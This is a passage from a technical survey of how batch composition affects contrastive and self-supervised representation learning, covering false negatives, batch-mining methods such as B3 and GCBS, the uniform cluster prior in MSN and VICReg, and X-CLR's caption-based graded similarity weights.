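This matters in recommenders, which usually try to predict what a user will choose. Suppose item A makes up 10% of all choices and 20% of the choices of users like this one, while item B makes up 0.1% and 5%. The ratios are 2 and 50, so the model should rank B first, although the user is four times as likely to choose A. The usual correction subtracts the logarithm of each item's sampling probability from its score during training:

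$$\ell_i = -\log \frac{e^{\,s_{ii}/\tau - \log q_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} e^{\,s_{ij}/\tau - \log q_j}}$$

Subtracting $\log q_j$ in the exponent is the same as dividing the item's term by $q_j$. Each item appears in proportion to $q_j$ and is weighted by $1/q_j$, so the two factors cancel on average, and the sum over the sampled negatives becomes proportional to a sum over the whole catalog. The best score is then $\tau \log p(y \mid x)$, plus a term that is the same for every item. When the system serves users, it ranks by the plain score $s$, which places A above B.

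In a fixed dataset, $q_j$ can be found by counting. If the catalog keeps changing, developers need a running estimate, and errors are most serious for rare items, where a small $q_j$ means a large weight. The correction also does nothing for items that are never used as positives, because they do not appear in any batch unless developers add negatives from the full catalog.

For question answering, it is less obvious that popularity should count in a passage's favor, since it partly reflects which questions someone chose to collect. The DPR table is weak evidence that the popularity penalty does harm. When negatives came from outside the batch, using random passages, which carry no such penalty, gave top-5 accuracy 4.4 points higher than using the passages of other questions. But the gap was much smaller for top-20 accuracy and reversed for top-100 accuracy.

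### Counting false negatives

A passage that answers another question in the batch may answer this one too. If a share f of the corpus also answers the query, and the rest of the batch is a random draw from that corpus, then

$$\text{expected false negatives} = (B-1)\,f, \qquad P(\text{at least one}) = 1-(1-f)^{B-1}$$

In DPR's collection, f = 0.0001 would mean that about 2,100 passages answer the same question, which is a lot for a specific fact. Even then, a batch of 128 would hold only 0.013 false negatives per question, a batch of 1,024 about 0.1, and a batch of 32,768, the size CLIP used, 3.3. Shah, Badhe and Kathrotia (2026), in *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework*, likewise associate false negatives with large batches and narrow domains. Strictly, f should be the share of training positives that also answer the query, because every passage in a batch is a positive for some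 query. That share can be well above the share of the whole collection.

If a batch contains k false negatives that match the query exactly as well as the positive does, the model cannot give the positive a probability above 1/(k + 1), and the loss cannot fall below log(k + 1). The lasting harm depends on the labels. Training only lowers the query's similarity to a good match that nobody labeled, but if each false negative is the labeled positive for the same query in another training pair, those pairs raise the similarity and partly offset the decrease.

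*Towards Building General Purpose Embedding Models for Industry 4.0 Agents* (Constantinides, Lin and Patel, 2025) uses data in which f is very large. Its nine search tasks, such as listing the sensors that can monitor a given machine, were built from international standards on machine maintenance. The last column below applies the formula to a batch of 32 drawn entirely from one task, assuming all items are equally common.

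| Task | Items | Relevant items per query | f | Expected false negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine to sensors | 53 | 12.6 | 24% | 7.4 |
| Component to failure modes | 6 | 1.0 | 17% | 5.2 |
| Failure mode to sensors | 53 | 4.5 | 8.5% | 2.6 |
| Equipment unit to subunits | 1,191 | 33.1 | 2.8% | 0.9 |
| Sensor to failure modes | 55 | 1.0 | 1.8% | 0.6 |

When a query has only one relevant item, its false negatives are additional copies of that item that entered the batch as positives for other queries.

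Constantinides and colleagues compared an in-batch softmax loss with a loss that scores one labeled pair at a time. The pairwise loss pulls a relevant pair together and pushes an irrelevant pair apart until their distance reaches a set margin. They report that in-batch negatives hurt performance, which they attribute to false negatives.

False negatives could plausibly explain the in-batch loss's weaker result, since up to seven of the 31 negatives were false. But the pairwise loss also trained on labeled negatives, in equal number to the positives, while the in-batch loss had only the positive pairs. Since the dataset lists every relevant item for each query, one could remove only the false negatives from the softmax. If the in-batch loss then caught up, false negatives would be the cause.

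### Random and sorted batches

In a large and varied corpus, the opposite problem is more common, because most negatives in a random batch are too easy for the model to learn much from. Filling the batch with similar examples makes the negatives harder, but it also raises f, since the passages most similar to the right answer include the other right answers.

*BatchSampler* (Yang, Huang et al., 2023) compares three ways of filling a batch: random sampling, taking the nearest neighbors of one example, and its own method, which falls between the two. This method draws M random candidates for each example and links the example to the few most similar. It then takes a random walk along these links, returning to the starting example with probability α at each step, and fills the batch with the examples it visits. Raising M or α makes the examples in a batch more similar. The method rebuilds the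 links from the model's current embeddings as training proceeds.

On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten equal classes, about 10% of the images in a random batch share any given image's class. By the end of training, batches built from links to the true nearest neighbors contained more than 22% false negatives, while those built from random candidates contained about 13%. Accuracy was 92.1% with random batches, 90.5% with nearest-neighbor links and 92.5% with the BatchSampler links.

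The pattern was similar for sentence embeddings. On seven tests that compare a model's similarity scores with human ratings, the average was 75.6 for random batches, 72.3 for nearest neighbors and 76.7 for BatchSampler. BatchSampler's 1.1-point gain over random batches required an α of 0.7. With α at 0.1, 0.3 or 0.5, it scored between 71.7 and 72.4, which is 3.2 to 3.9 points below random batches, so using it without tuning could easily make results worse.

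*Global Selection of Contrastive Batches via Optimization on Sample Permutations* (Sachidananda, Yang and Zhu, 2023) introduces Global Contrastive Batch Sampling (GCBS), which reorders the whole dataset before each pass through it. GCBS embeds every example and marks the pairs whose similarity exceeds a high threshold. It then uses a 1969 algorithm for reordering sparse matrices to place the examples in each marked pair close together, and cuts the new order into consecutive batches. Every example still appears exactly once per pass.

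The aim is to bring the batch loss closer to the loss over all possible negatives. With the similarities fixed and batches of k examples, Sachidananda and colleagues bound the gap between the two:

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{all}} - \mathcal{L}^{\text{batch}} \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\tau}\Big(\max_{j} s_{ij} - \min_{j \in B_i} s_{ij}\Big) + \log\frac{N}{k}$$

Here $B_i$ is the batch that contains example $i$. The bound tightens when even the easiest negative in the batch is similar to the anchor. In a test on Ruby code, the reordering had cut the measured gap 40% by the last pass.

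GCBS raised a leading code-search model's average score across six programming languages from 74.4 to 76.6, where 100 means the right piece of code always came first. Gains on sentence similarity were smaller, ranging from 0.05 to 1.03 points across six models. One pass over the Ruby data took 502 seconds with GCBS, compared with 381 for random batches and 883 for a method that adds one hard negative per example.

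A smaller gap is not always an improvement, because the loss over all possible negatives includes every false negative in the dataset, and GCBS has no step for removing them. The omission may do little damage when each piece of code has its own description, but the same procedure on the maintenance data would put interchangeable answers in the same batch.

### B3

Thirukovalluru, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Batch Barrier (B3) of Contrastive Learning via Smart Batch Mining*, combined sorted batches with a rule for leaving out likely false negatives. They prepare all the batches before training begins:

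1. A teacher, which is an embedding model trained earlier, ranks all the positives in the dataset by their similarity to each query.
2. For each query, B3 discards the top p positions, where most other right answers should be, and keeps the next m = 100. Thirukovalluru and colleagues set p to 30 for retrieval and to 70 for questions about images. For classification, they removed only the correct label.
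3. Each query gets a link to the 100 examples kept for it. This produces a graph with few links relative to its size.
4. A clustering algorithm, METIS, divides the graph into clusters of K examples while cutting as few links as it can. Members of a cluster therefore tend to be hard negatives for one another.
5. Each batch of B examples combines B/K clusters chosen at random.

With B = 512 and K = 32, for example, a query shares its batch with 31 examples from its own cluster and 480 from 15 others. They chose K by experiment because their theory supports both larger and smaller values. A bound like that of GCBS favors many strong negatives in each batch, but an earlier result on contrastive learning implies that too many will separate examples that belong together.

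B3 was tested by fine-tuning general vision-language models and evaluating them on MMEB, a benchmark of 36 tasks that mix text and images. The best versions, called B3++, also add five hard negatives per query. They averaged 68.1% with about 2 billion parameters and 72.0% with about 7 billion, compared with 65.2% and 70.7% for the best earlier models of those sizes. The ablation on the smaller model, with batches of 1,024, shows where the gains came from.

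| Training setup | Average | Retrieval | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random batches, no instructions on the positives | 62.6 | 65.8 | 62.8 |
| Random batches | 65.4 | 66.3 | 66.5 |
| Random batches plus 5 hard negatives | 67.1 | 68.6 | 67.0 |
| B3 | 67.9 | 70.6 | 66.9 |
| B3++ | 68.1 | 70.9 | 67.0 |

The instructions tell the model what kind of positive it is embedding, such as a class label or a caption. They added 2.7 points, and the batches added 2.5. B3 also beat random batches that had five extra hard negatives, using about half the compute. Most of its benefit was in retrieval, which gained 4.2 points, while classification hardly changed.

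B3's lead over random batches was largest when batches were small. It was more than 14 points at the smallest batch sizes, starting from 32, and about 2.5 points at 1,024. At a batch size of 64, B3 already beat the previous record for 2-billion-parameter models. The low temperature of 0.02 helps explain this pattern. At that temperature, a negative whose similarity is 0.1 lower than another's gets only 1/148 as much weight in the gradient, so a small random batch with no close match supplies almost no signal.

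Cluster size mattered little. With batches of 512, the average was 67.4 for K = 8, 67.6 for K = 32 and 67.3 when one cluster filled the whole batch. These small differences may not hold up in repeated runs. Replacing the 2-billion-parameter teacher with a 7-billion-parameter one also made no difference, and Thirukovalluru and colleagues add in the final version of the paper that B3 works well with considerably weaker teachers. Lowering p reduced performance, most visibly in small batches, a drop they attribute to false negatives.

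They also write that earlier batch-mining methods, including BatchSampler, took no account of false negatives. That is unfair to BatchSampler, which uses random candidates to reduce them. Its protection is indirect, though, because it only makes high-ranking matches less likely to share a batch, while B3 removes particular ones.

### Filtering and its errors

A rank cut-off like B3's removes the same number of top-ranked candidates, p, for every query in a task, although queries differ in how many right answers they have. Suppose the teacher ranks perfectly and p is 30. For a query with 5 other right answers, the filter removes all 5 but also the 25 hardest true negatives. For a query with 50, it leaves 20 false negatives among the 100 candidates it keeps.

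DPR used a simpler filter for its BM25 negatives, rejecting any passage that contained the exact text of the answer. This filter leaves a passage among the negatives if it gives the right answer in different words. If the answer is "1969", the filter also rejects passages that mention 1969 in connection with something else. DPR did not apply this filter to its in-batch negatives.

*RocketQA* instead used a cross-encoder to remove likely false negatives from its hard negatives. A cross-encoder reads the question and passage together, so it can judge how they relate in more detail than an embedding model, which must compress each one separately. Cross-encoders are too slow to search a whole collection but fast enough to check a short list. Shah and colleagues describe using large language models for the same purpose and cite work in which detecting false negatives improved training.

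Even a good filter for false negatives can discard many useful passages. If 10 of 100 high-ranking candidates are false negatives, a filter that catches 90% of them but also rejects 10% of the true negatives removes 9 of each. If only 1 of the 100 were a false negative, the filter would reject about 10 true negatives to catch it. The rejected true negatives are probably also among the most useful, since the embedding model has most to learn from those most easily mistaken for right answers. A gentler option is to keep the doubtful passages and give them graded similarity targets.

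### Batches from a single source

General-purpose embedding models train on many datasets at once, such as medical abstracts, forum posts, and code, which differ in style as well as content. When a batch mixes these datasets, a model can rule out most negatives by recognizing which dataset they came from, without learning what the passages mean.

In a batch of 1,024 examples drawn evenly from 20 datasets, a model that guesses at random has an InfoNCE loss of log 1,024, or 6.9 nats. A model that recognizes only which dataset an example comes from narrows the choice to about 51 candidates and lowers the loss to 3.9. This shortcut achieves 43% of the possible reduction in loss. If all 1,024 examples come from one dataset, recognizing the dataset does not reduce the loss.

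For this reason, the developers of several embedding models fill each batch from a single source. Thirukovalluru and colleagues tested a version of this method that they trace to GritLM, a 2024 language model that also produces embeddings. This version fills each batch with random examples from one task, and it scored below every version of B3 at every batch size. But B3 also forms its clusters within each task, so the comparison measures what mining adds to single-source batches, not whether single-source batches are better than mixed ones.

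Drawing each batch from a single task increases false negatives. In the maintenance data, the machine-to-sensor task supplies about 3% of the positive pairs. For a query from that task, a batch of 32 would contain about 0.25 false negatives if mixed in proportion and 7.4 if drawn from that task alone. Small sources are also awkward to batch this way. This task, for example, has only about 126 pairs, too few to fill four batches.

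Another problem arises when one index serves all the sources. If a medical passage never shares a batch with a legal question, the loss never directly lowers their similarity, just as with the fixed batches that Lee and colleagues analyzed. The model can then separate them only by generalizing from what it learned within each source. Mixing a few clusters from different sources in each batch would restore some of those comparisons, but would also bring back part of the shortcut.

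### When a better batch does not mean better negatives

When a new way of building batches improves a model, the negatives may not be the reason. Evidence for this comes from a customer-support system at the software company Intuit. In *From Gradient-Boosted Trees to Deep Recommenders*, Sharma, Parekh and colleagues (2026) trained a model to predict which of nine products a customer would accept during a support call. In one experiment they used only binary cross-entropy, a separable loss that scores each pairing of a call segment and a product independently.

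They then changed the mix of training units in the batches. Some units held one product that the customer had accepted and three that the customer had not. The rest came from calls in which the customer accepted nothing. Units with an accepted product made up about a third of the total under random batching and half in the new batches. The scores are F1, which balances missed recommendations against wrong ones, at three moments in the call.

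| Share of units with an accepted product | First 20 utterances | Next 20 utterances | Moment a recommendation is likeliest |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 0.468 | 0.502 | 0.491 |
| One half | 0.478 | 0.544 | 0.529 |

Raising the share of calls with an accepted product from a third to a half doubles their weight relative to the rest, so the model minimizes a different objective. That objective apparently suits the evaluation better, since Sharma and colleagues score only calls in which the customer accepted something. The improvement cannot come from harder comparisons within the batch, because the loss is separable.

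The size of the effect is uncertain. In related experiments, results varied by about one percentage point between random seeds, which is as large as the gain at the start of the call. The scores for random batching are also identical to those of an earlier run that trained on half the data. If the 50:50 run used all the data, some of the gain may come from the extra examples.

Constantinides and colleagues saw a similar effect with their pairwise loss, which is also separable. They varied the share of positive pairs in batches of 32 from none to all, using five random seeds, and balanced batches did best overall.

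Of the three batch-mining methods, BatchSampler is the most exposed to this problem. GCBS and B3 place each example in exactly one batch per pass, so they change which examples it is batched with but not how often it is trained on. BatchSampler's random walk can return to well-connected examples more often than to isolated ones, which changes both. To separate the two effects, one could record how often each example appeared in the BatchSampler run, then train on random batches in which each example appears the same number of times as it did in that run.

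## The same images grouped into different batches

In *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning*, Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) trained image models on ImageNet with two samplers that differed in which images they put in the same batch, but not in how often each image appeared. One filled each batch with equal numbers of images from 960 of the 1,000 classes. The other drew more images from each of only a few classes. Only the samplers used the class labels. The batch size stayed the same, unlike in SimCLR's batch-size experiments.

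An image is equally likely to enter a batch under either sampler. Suppose its class has N images. If the first sampler takes n images from each of 960 of the 1,000 classes, the image's chance is 960/1,000 × n/N, or 0.96n/N. If the second takes 480n images from each of two classes, the chance is 2/1,000 × 480n/N, which is also 0.96n/N.

The few-class batches held 8 classes for SimCLR, which used batches of 4,096 images, and 2 classes for MSN (Masked Siamese Networks) and VICReg, which used batches of 1,024. The exact contrast for MSN is uncertain because the paper's training details list 10 classes against 100. All three methods train a network to give similar outputs for two altered copies of an image. Each loss also has a part, computed over the batch, that stops the network from giving every image the same output.

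For comparison, Assran and colleagues trained two methods whose losses do not compare images with each other. MAE hides parts of an image and predicts the missing pixels. In data2vec, the network receives a partly hidden image and predicts the features that a slowly changing copy of itself computes from the whole image. The table gives the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on each model's frozen features.

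| Method | ImageNet, 960 classes per batch | ImageNet, few classes per batch |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 66.9 | 55.8 |
| MSN | 77.1 | 59.4 |
| VICReg | 69.1 | 51.4 |
| data2vec | 41.5 | 40.6 |
| MAE | 65.9 | 65.8 |

In the paper, SimCLR lost 11.2 points, and MSN and VICReg each lost 17.7. With labels for only 1% of the images, MSN lost 38.2 points and VICReg lost 30.5. The three methods also lost 8 to 17 points at telling species apart and 3 to 6 at counting objects. Their scores on two tests of judging distance changed by less than 2 points, some rising and others falling. The features apparently kept information about the layout of a scene but lost information about what was in it.

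Few-class batches make updates more uneven under any loss, because one batch may be all terriers and parachutes and the next all teapots and trucks. MAE's accuracy barely changed, which suggests that uneven updates do little harm by themselves. The comparison is imperfect because MAE used a larger network and trained for 800 epochs instead of 300. SimCLR and VICReg used a ResNet-50, whose batch normalization may have caused some of their drop in accuracy. But MSN's accuracy fell just as far as VICReg's, and its encoder was a vision transformer, which normalizes each image separately.

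### What MSN's loss rewards

MSN compares each image with K learned vectors called prototypes, which act as cluster centers, and outputs the image's probability of belonging to each cluster. Write $p_i$ for these probabilities, $p_i^+$ for those of the image's other copy, and $\bar p$ for the average of $p_i$ over the batch. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B} H(p_i^+, p_i) \;-\; \lambda H(\bar p), \qquad H(\bar p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} \bar p_k \log \bar p_k$$

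The first term is a cross-entropy that is lowest when the model confidently assigns both copies of an image to the same cluster. The model could satisfy it by putting every image in one cluster. The second term prevents this by rewarding high entropy in the average prediction over the batch, which is highest when the images are spread evenly over the clusters. Some language models use a similar penalty to keep their expert subnetworks evenly used.

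Suppose there are four clusters and the batch is half dogs and half cars. If the clusters follow class, the average prediction is (½, ½, 0, 0), with an entropy of log 2, or 0.69. If the model also splits each class by pose, into front and side views, the average is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼) and the entropy is log 4, or 1.39. The first term can be zero either way, so the loss is lower when the clusters encode pose. If the batch instead held four classes in equal numbers, clustering by class alone would give an entropy of log 4, and also splitting by pose would not lower the loss.

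The next batch may contain birds and boats. For all four clusters to be filled in every batch, they have to represent something that varies within every class, such as pose or texture. With the experiment's 1,024 prototypes, the highest possible entropy is 6.93. Assigning one cluster to each class gives an entropy of 6.87 in a batch of 960 classes but only 0.69 in a batch of two. With the 100 and 10 classes in the training details, it gives 4.61 and 2.30.

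The gradient shows how the other images change an image's target:

$$\frac{\partial\,(-\lambda H(\bar p))}{\partial p_{ik}} = \frac{\lambda}{B}\left(\log \bar p_k + 1\right)$$

The more of the batch a cluster already holds, the more this term discourages putting another image there. It therefore pushes a photograph of a dog out of the dog cluster more strongly when half the batch is dogs than when the batch contains no other dogs.

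Four clusters based purely on viewpoint would also reach log 4 in a balanced batch, so the entropy term alone does not make the model group images by class rather than pose. To see what the prototypes represented, Assran and colleagues trained an image generator to reconstruct pictures from MSN's embeddings and then gave it the prototypes. Pictures generated from the same prototype tended to share an ImageNet class when MSN had been trained on 960-class batches, and a shape, pose or texture when it had been trained on few-class batches.

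### Other ways of enforcing balance

SwAV, another clustering method, requires even clusters instead of just favoring them. In a batch of B images with K clusters, each cluster must receive a total weight of B/K, and each image's weights must sum to 1. The Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm approximates this by alternately rescaling the weights for each cluster and each image. With four clusters and two equally sized classes, each class has to spread over at least two clusters. Assran and colleagues included SwAV in their theory but did not train it with the two samplers.

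VICReg has no explicit clusters. It pushes each coordinate of the embedding to vary by at least a minimum amount across the batch, and pushes the coordinates to be uncorrelated. If the embeddings encoded only class, a batch of C classes would contain C distinct points, which can vary in at most C − 1 independent directions. That is at most 959 directions for a batch with 960 classes, but only one for a batch with two classes. To make the embeddings vary in more directions, the network has to use differences within each class.

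Assran and colleagues prove that a simplified VICReg loss is equivalent to a form of K-means, a clustering method that works best when clusters have similar sizes. They assume that matching the two copies of each image carries far more weight than the batch statistics. In their own VICReg runs, the matching and variance terms had the same weight, 25, so the proof applies to those runs only loosely.

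Even random batches distort VICReg's statistics somewhat. *Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* (2026) shows that the expected batch loss equals the full-data loss plus an error of order 1/B, where B is the batch size. A larger batch reduces this error, but it would not help much if it still contained only two classes.

For SimCLR, the composition of the negatives gives a more direct explanation. Guessing at random among 4,096 images gives a loss of log 4,096, or 8.3 nats. Recognizing the image's class lowers this by 6.9 nats when the batch has 960 classes, but by only 2.1 when it has 8. Any further reduction must come from differences between images of the same class. The loss also pushes each image away from all its negatives, which include 511 images of its own class in the 8-class batch but only about three in the 960-class batch.

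### How unusual the batches were

Assran and colleagues call the second sampler "class-imbalanced", although the classes in a batch are equally common. The other 992 or 998 classes are absent from the batch. The experiment therefore tests the effect of missing classes, not the effect of the long tail in real data, where a few classes are common and many are rare.

A random batch of 1,024 images drawn from 1,000 equally common classes contains images from about 640 classes. *On the Alignment Between Supervised and Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) shows that the probability of one class ever filling half of such a batch over 300 epochs of ImageNet is below $10^{-200}$, so a two-class batch would practically never occur by chance.

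Each method was trained at only two settings, so the results do not show how quickly accuracy falls as classes disappear from the batch. They are most relevant to training that groups similar data, whether on purpose or by accident, for example by reading files in class order without shuffling. Single-source batches are a milder case. *DINOv3* (2025), a large image model from Meta that uses SwAV's balancing procedure, drew 10% of its batches entirely from ImageNet, but these batches of 4,096 images still covered nearly all of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

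### Replacing the uniform prior

If the dataset itself is imbalanced, even a perfectly representative batch conflicts with a preference for equal clusters. Assran and colleagues call this preference the hidden uniform prior, meaning a built-in assumption that the useful features divide the data evenly. They made it adjustable in a version of MSN called PMSN, which replaces the entropy term with a penalty on the distance between the average prediction and any chosen distribution π:

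$$+\,\lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar p \,\|\, \pi), \qquad \text{for example } \pi_k \propto k^{-\tau}$$

With a uniform π, this is MSN's own loss up to a constant. The power law in the example makes the cluster sizes unequal, and a higher τ makes them more unequal.

They first tried it on gray CIFAR-10 photographs with a handwritten digit pasted into the top left corner. The photographs' ten classes were equally common, but the digits followed a power law with τ = 0.5, so the most common digit appeared in about 20% of the images and the rarest in about 6%. With a matching power-law prior, the images nearest to a given one in the embedding space had the same digit. With a uniform prior, the neighbors had different digits, so the network had discarded that information.

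The set-up exaggerates the pressure to do so. Clustering by digit gives an entropy of 2.23, about 0.07 below the maximum of 2.30, but Assran and colleagues set λ to 100 here, which turns that difference into a penalty of about 7. They set λ to 1 in their ImageNet runs and to 5 in their iNaturalist runs.

iNaturalist 2018 has about 430,000 photographs of 8,142 species, some far more common than others. The table compares PMSN models trained on it with three priors.

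| Prior | Species (iNaturalist) | Objects (CIFAR-100) | Scenes (Places205) | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 29.1 | 59.4 | 36.9 | 69.4 |
| Power law, τ = 0.25 | 30.1 | 60.1 | 37.7 | 71.1 |
| True species frequencies | 32.1 | 60.3 | 38.3 | 71.5 |

The gains are modest but consistent, and the largest come from using frequencies that developers would not normally know. On ImageNet, where the classes are nearly equal, the power-law prior lowered species accuracy from 41.9% to 22.0% and CIFAR-100 accuracy from 81.7% to 63.8%. A mismatched prior should lower accuracy, but these drops are surprisingly large. If the model had kept its clusters exactly equal, the penalty under this prior would have been less than 0.04 before weighting, so something else about that run may have contributed.

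Another option is to keep the uniform prior and sample rare species more often. Assran and colleagues tried this on iNaturalist, choosing each species with a probability that grew with the square root of its frequency. Species accuracy fell from 29.1% to 23.4%. They suggest it fell because the model saw the same few photographs of rare species repeatedly and missed many photographs of common ones. Unlike the main experiment, this one also changed how often each image appeared.

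### An unrepresentative batch and an imbalanced dataset

Almpanakis and Kreshuk (2026) measured two problems separately in *Dataset-Level Regularization for Joint-Embedding Self-Supervised Learning*. In the ImageNet experiments, the batches misrepresent a dataset that suits a uniform prior. In the iNaturalist experiments, the batches represent the dataset, but the prior does not suit it.

The method runs the whole dataset through the network every half epoch and stores a target for each image. In one version, it projects the embeddings onto random directions, ranks all the images along each one, and gives each image the matching position on a bell curve. An image at the 90th percentile along a direction gets a target of 1.28. If the ranking used only a batch of similar images, the same image might fall in the middle and get a target of 0.

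When targets are fixed between refreshes, an image's loss does not depend on the other images in its batch. Almpanakis and Kreshuk found that small batches could give gradients opposed to the full-data gradient, while freshly stored targets reproduced the full-data gradient exactly. But the stored targets did not correct for class imbalance. As the researchers removed images from some classes, the full-data gradient for those classes moved away from the gradient for a balanced dataset, and so did the gradient from the stored targets. Balancing the stored targets across classes required labels.

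Even so, better estimates helped rare classes. On medical images where some classes had been made rare artificially, the method found 6 to 11 percentage points more of the rare-class examples than the corresponding batch-based methods. *IConE* (Almpanakis and Kreshuk, 2026) describes an earlier method by the same researchers that keeps a learned vector for every image and pushes all these vectors apart, whether or not their images are in the batch. With batches of 64, that method also did best on rare classes among those they compared.

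Other work supports the view that representative batches are not enough. Nguyen, Aeron and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets*, studied contrastive losses with negatives drawn at random from the whole dataset. If the network can place embeddings freely and the data has one large class and several equally rare ones, the best solution gives all the rare classes the same embedding once the imbalance passes a threshold. In *Understanding Self-supervised Contrastive Learning through Supervised Objectives* (2025), SimCLR scored 20.8% after training on 115,846 ImageNet images with equally sized classes and 13.7% with the same number of images in a long-tailed distribution. That comparison changes the dataset as well as the batches, and the long-tailed version has fewer examples of most classes.

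Accuracy on imbalanced data can also change for reasons that have little to do with rarity. In *Why Prototypes Collapse*, Arteaga, Aasan and colleagues (2025) trained two prototype methods, CARP and DINO, on iNaturalist, updating the prototypes separately from the encoder to stop them from becoming near-copies of one another. With each method, accuracy on common and rare species moved in the same direction. CARP gained 3.1 points on species with more than 100 images and 3.4 on those with at most 20, while DINO lost 10.3 and 8.8. Arteaga and colleagues attribute DINO's losses to its high sensitivity to prototypes that are too diverse.

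Newer objectives still favor even spreading. *Information theoretic underpinning of self-supervised learning by clustering* (2026) derives equal clusters as a design goal. *LeJEPA* (2025) drops the clusters but pushes embeddings toward a Gaussian distribution with the same spread in every direction. In *LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be*, Das and Chaudhari (2026) argue that this target is too strict because it requires an embedding's length to be independent of its direction. Without that requirement, their version matched LeJEPA's ImageNet accuracy in 4.7 times fewer epochs. It still targets evenly spread directions, so it does not adapt the prior to imbalanced classes.

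DINOv3 changed the data instead, selecting 1.7 billion images from about 17 billion on Instagram by grouping similar images into clusters and sampling evenly across them. In a shorter test, a model trained on the balanced selection scored 81.3% on the species dataset iNaturalist 2021, compared with 70.1% for one trained on the raw images. On ImageNet, the model trained on the balanced selection was slightly more accurate with a linear classifier (85.4% against 84.8%) but slightly less accurate with a nearest-neighbor classifier (79.4% against 80.1%). The selection changed which images the model saw as well as their balance, so the gain on iNaturalist cannot be credited to balance alone.

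## Similarity graphs and matchings built within a batch

InfoNCE treats every pair of examples in a batch as either a match or a mismatch. These judgments form a graph whose nodes are the examples in the batch, with a link between any two that should have similar embeddings. Sobal, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *X-Sample Contrastive Loss*, use this view to relate existing contrastive losses to one another and to design a new one, X-CLR. For a softmax loss, the term for anchor i is

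$$\ell_i = -\sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij} \log P_{ij}$$

As before, $P_{ij}$ is the softmax probability that the model gives item j, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight of the link from i to j. Each anchor's weights sum to 1 over the batch. The gradient with respect to the similarity of i and j is $(P_{ij} - w_{ij})/\tau$, so training pulls two items together when the model's probability is below the link's weight and pushes them apart when it is above.

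SimCLR links each anchor only to the other copy of the same image, with weight 1. *Supervised Contrastive Learning* links the anchor to every other item in the batch with the same label and divides the weight equally among them. If k other images in the batch share the anchor's label, the anchor has 2k + 1 positives, because each image appears as two copies.

The weights then depend on which images share the batch. In a random batch of 1,024 ImageNet images, an anchor shares its class with about one other image on average, but about 36% of the time it shares its class with none. If there is none, the anchor's second copy gets a weight of 1. If there is one, the second copy and both copies of the other image get 1/3 each.

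Dividing the weight equally is important. An alternative version of the loss sums the probabilities of all the positives before taking the logarithm, so the model can satisfy it by matching only the positives that are already closest. That version reached 67.4% on ImageNet, compared with 78.7% for equal weights.

### Graded links in X-CLR

Labels remove false negatives of the same class, but they treat a dog and a wolf as no more alike than a dog and a teapot. X-CLR gives every pair a graded weight based on the images' captions. A frozen text encoder turns each caption into an embedding, and the cosine similarity $G_{ij}$ of two captions sets the weight of the link between their images:

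$$w_{ij} = \frac{e^{G_{ij}/\tau_s}}{\sum_{k \neq i} e^{G_{ik}/\tau_s}}$$

The temperature $\tau_s$ controls how much weight goes to images other than the anchor's own second copy. Sobal and colleagues found that 0.1 worked best.

A batch might have three captions: "a dog runs across a field", "a puppy plays on a lawn" and "a truck on a highway". The first caption has a similarity of 0.8 to the second and 0.1 to the third. This simplified example compares the first image with a second copy of itself, which has a caption similarity of 1, and with one copy of each of the other images. The table shows the first image's target and how it changes when a different image and caption replace the puppy's.

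| Second caption | Similarity to the first | Weight on own copy | Weight on second image | Weight on truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "a puppy plays on a lawn" | 0.80 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 0.0001 |
| "a dog sprints through a field" | 0.95 | 0.622 | 0.378 | 0.0001 |
| "a bowl of soup" | 0.10 | 0.9998 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

If the model gives the second image a probability of 0.25, training pushes the puppy away from the first image but pulls the sprinting dog closer, whereas InfoNCE would push both away.

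The weights change from batch to batch, but they are consistent because the ratio of two weights depends only on the two caption similarities. If $\tau$ and $\tau_s$ are equal, image embeddings whose similarities match those of the captions minimize the loss in every batch. A real network can't match them exactly, so batch composition still affects which errors training corrects most strongly.

Batch size also changes the target. If every other caption has a similarity of 0.1 to the anchor's, the anchor's second copy gets 80% of the weight in a batch of 1,024 images but only 33% in a batch of 8,192, because the larger batch has many more unrelated images that each get a very small share.

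### How much the captions add

Sobal and colleagues trained X-CLR with a ResNet-50 image network on ImageNet and on two collections of captioned web images, CC3M (about 3 million images) and CC12M (about 12 million). ImageNet has no captions, so they made captions from the class names, such as "a photo of a dog". After 100 epochs with batches of 1,024, X-CLR scored 75.6% on ImageNet, compared with 74.3% for supervised contrastive learning and 63.4% for SimCLR. The standard deviations over five random seeds were below 0.2 points. They computed the caption similarities before training, so X-CLR took no longer per batch than SimCLR.

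On the web images, the gains over SimCLR were smaller, from 57.0% to 58.2% with CC3M and from 58.9% to 59.4% with CC12M. Graded weights account for little of the 17.2-point gain over CLIP with CC3M that the paper's abstract emphasizes, since SimCLR alone beat CLIP by 16 points on the same data.

The ImageNet comparison should also be interpreted carefully, because captions made from class names reveal the labels. Another experiment changes where the weights come from to help separate the two kinds of information. The last column gives accuracy on images with swapped backgrounds, which tests whether a model recognizes the object itself.

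| Source of the link weights | ImageNet | Mixed backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the same image only (SimCLR) | 63.2 | 38.3 |
| Same class only (supervised contrastive) | 74.4 | 58.8 |
| Sentence Transformer, the default text encoder | 75.6 | 62.3 |
| CLIP's text encoder | 74.4 | 64.2 |
| Llama 2 as text encoder | 40.9 | 36.0 |
| Distance in WordNet, a hierarchy of word meanings | 68.3 | 52.1 |
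| A random similarity for each pair of classes | 74.5 | 68.0 |

Most of X-CLR's improvement over SimCLR comes from information about which images share a class. On ImageNet, random similarities between classes did as well as class labels alone, and meaningful similarities added only about one point. On mixed backgrounds, the random similarities did best. This is evidence against the paper's suggestion that X-CLR separates objects from backgrounds because it captures real similarities between images.

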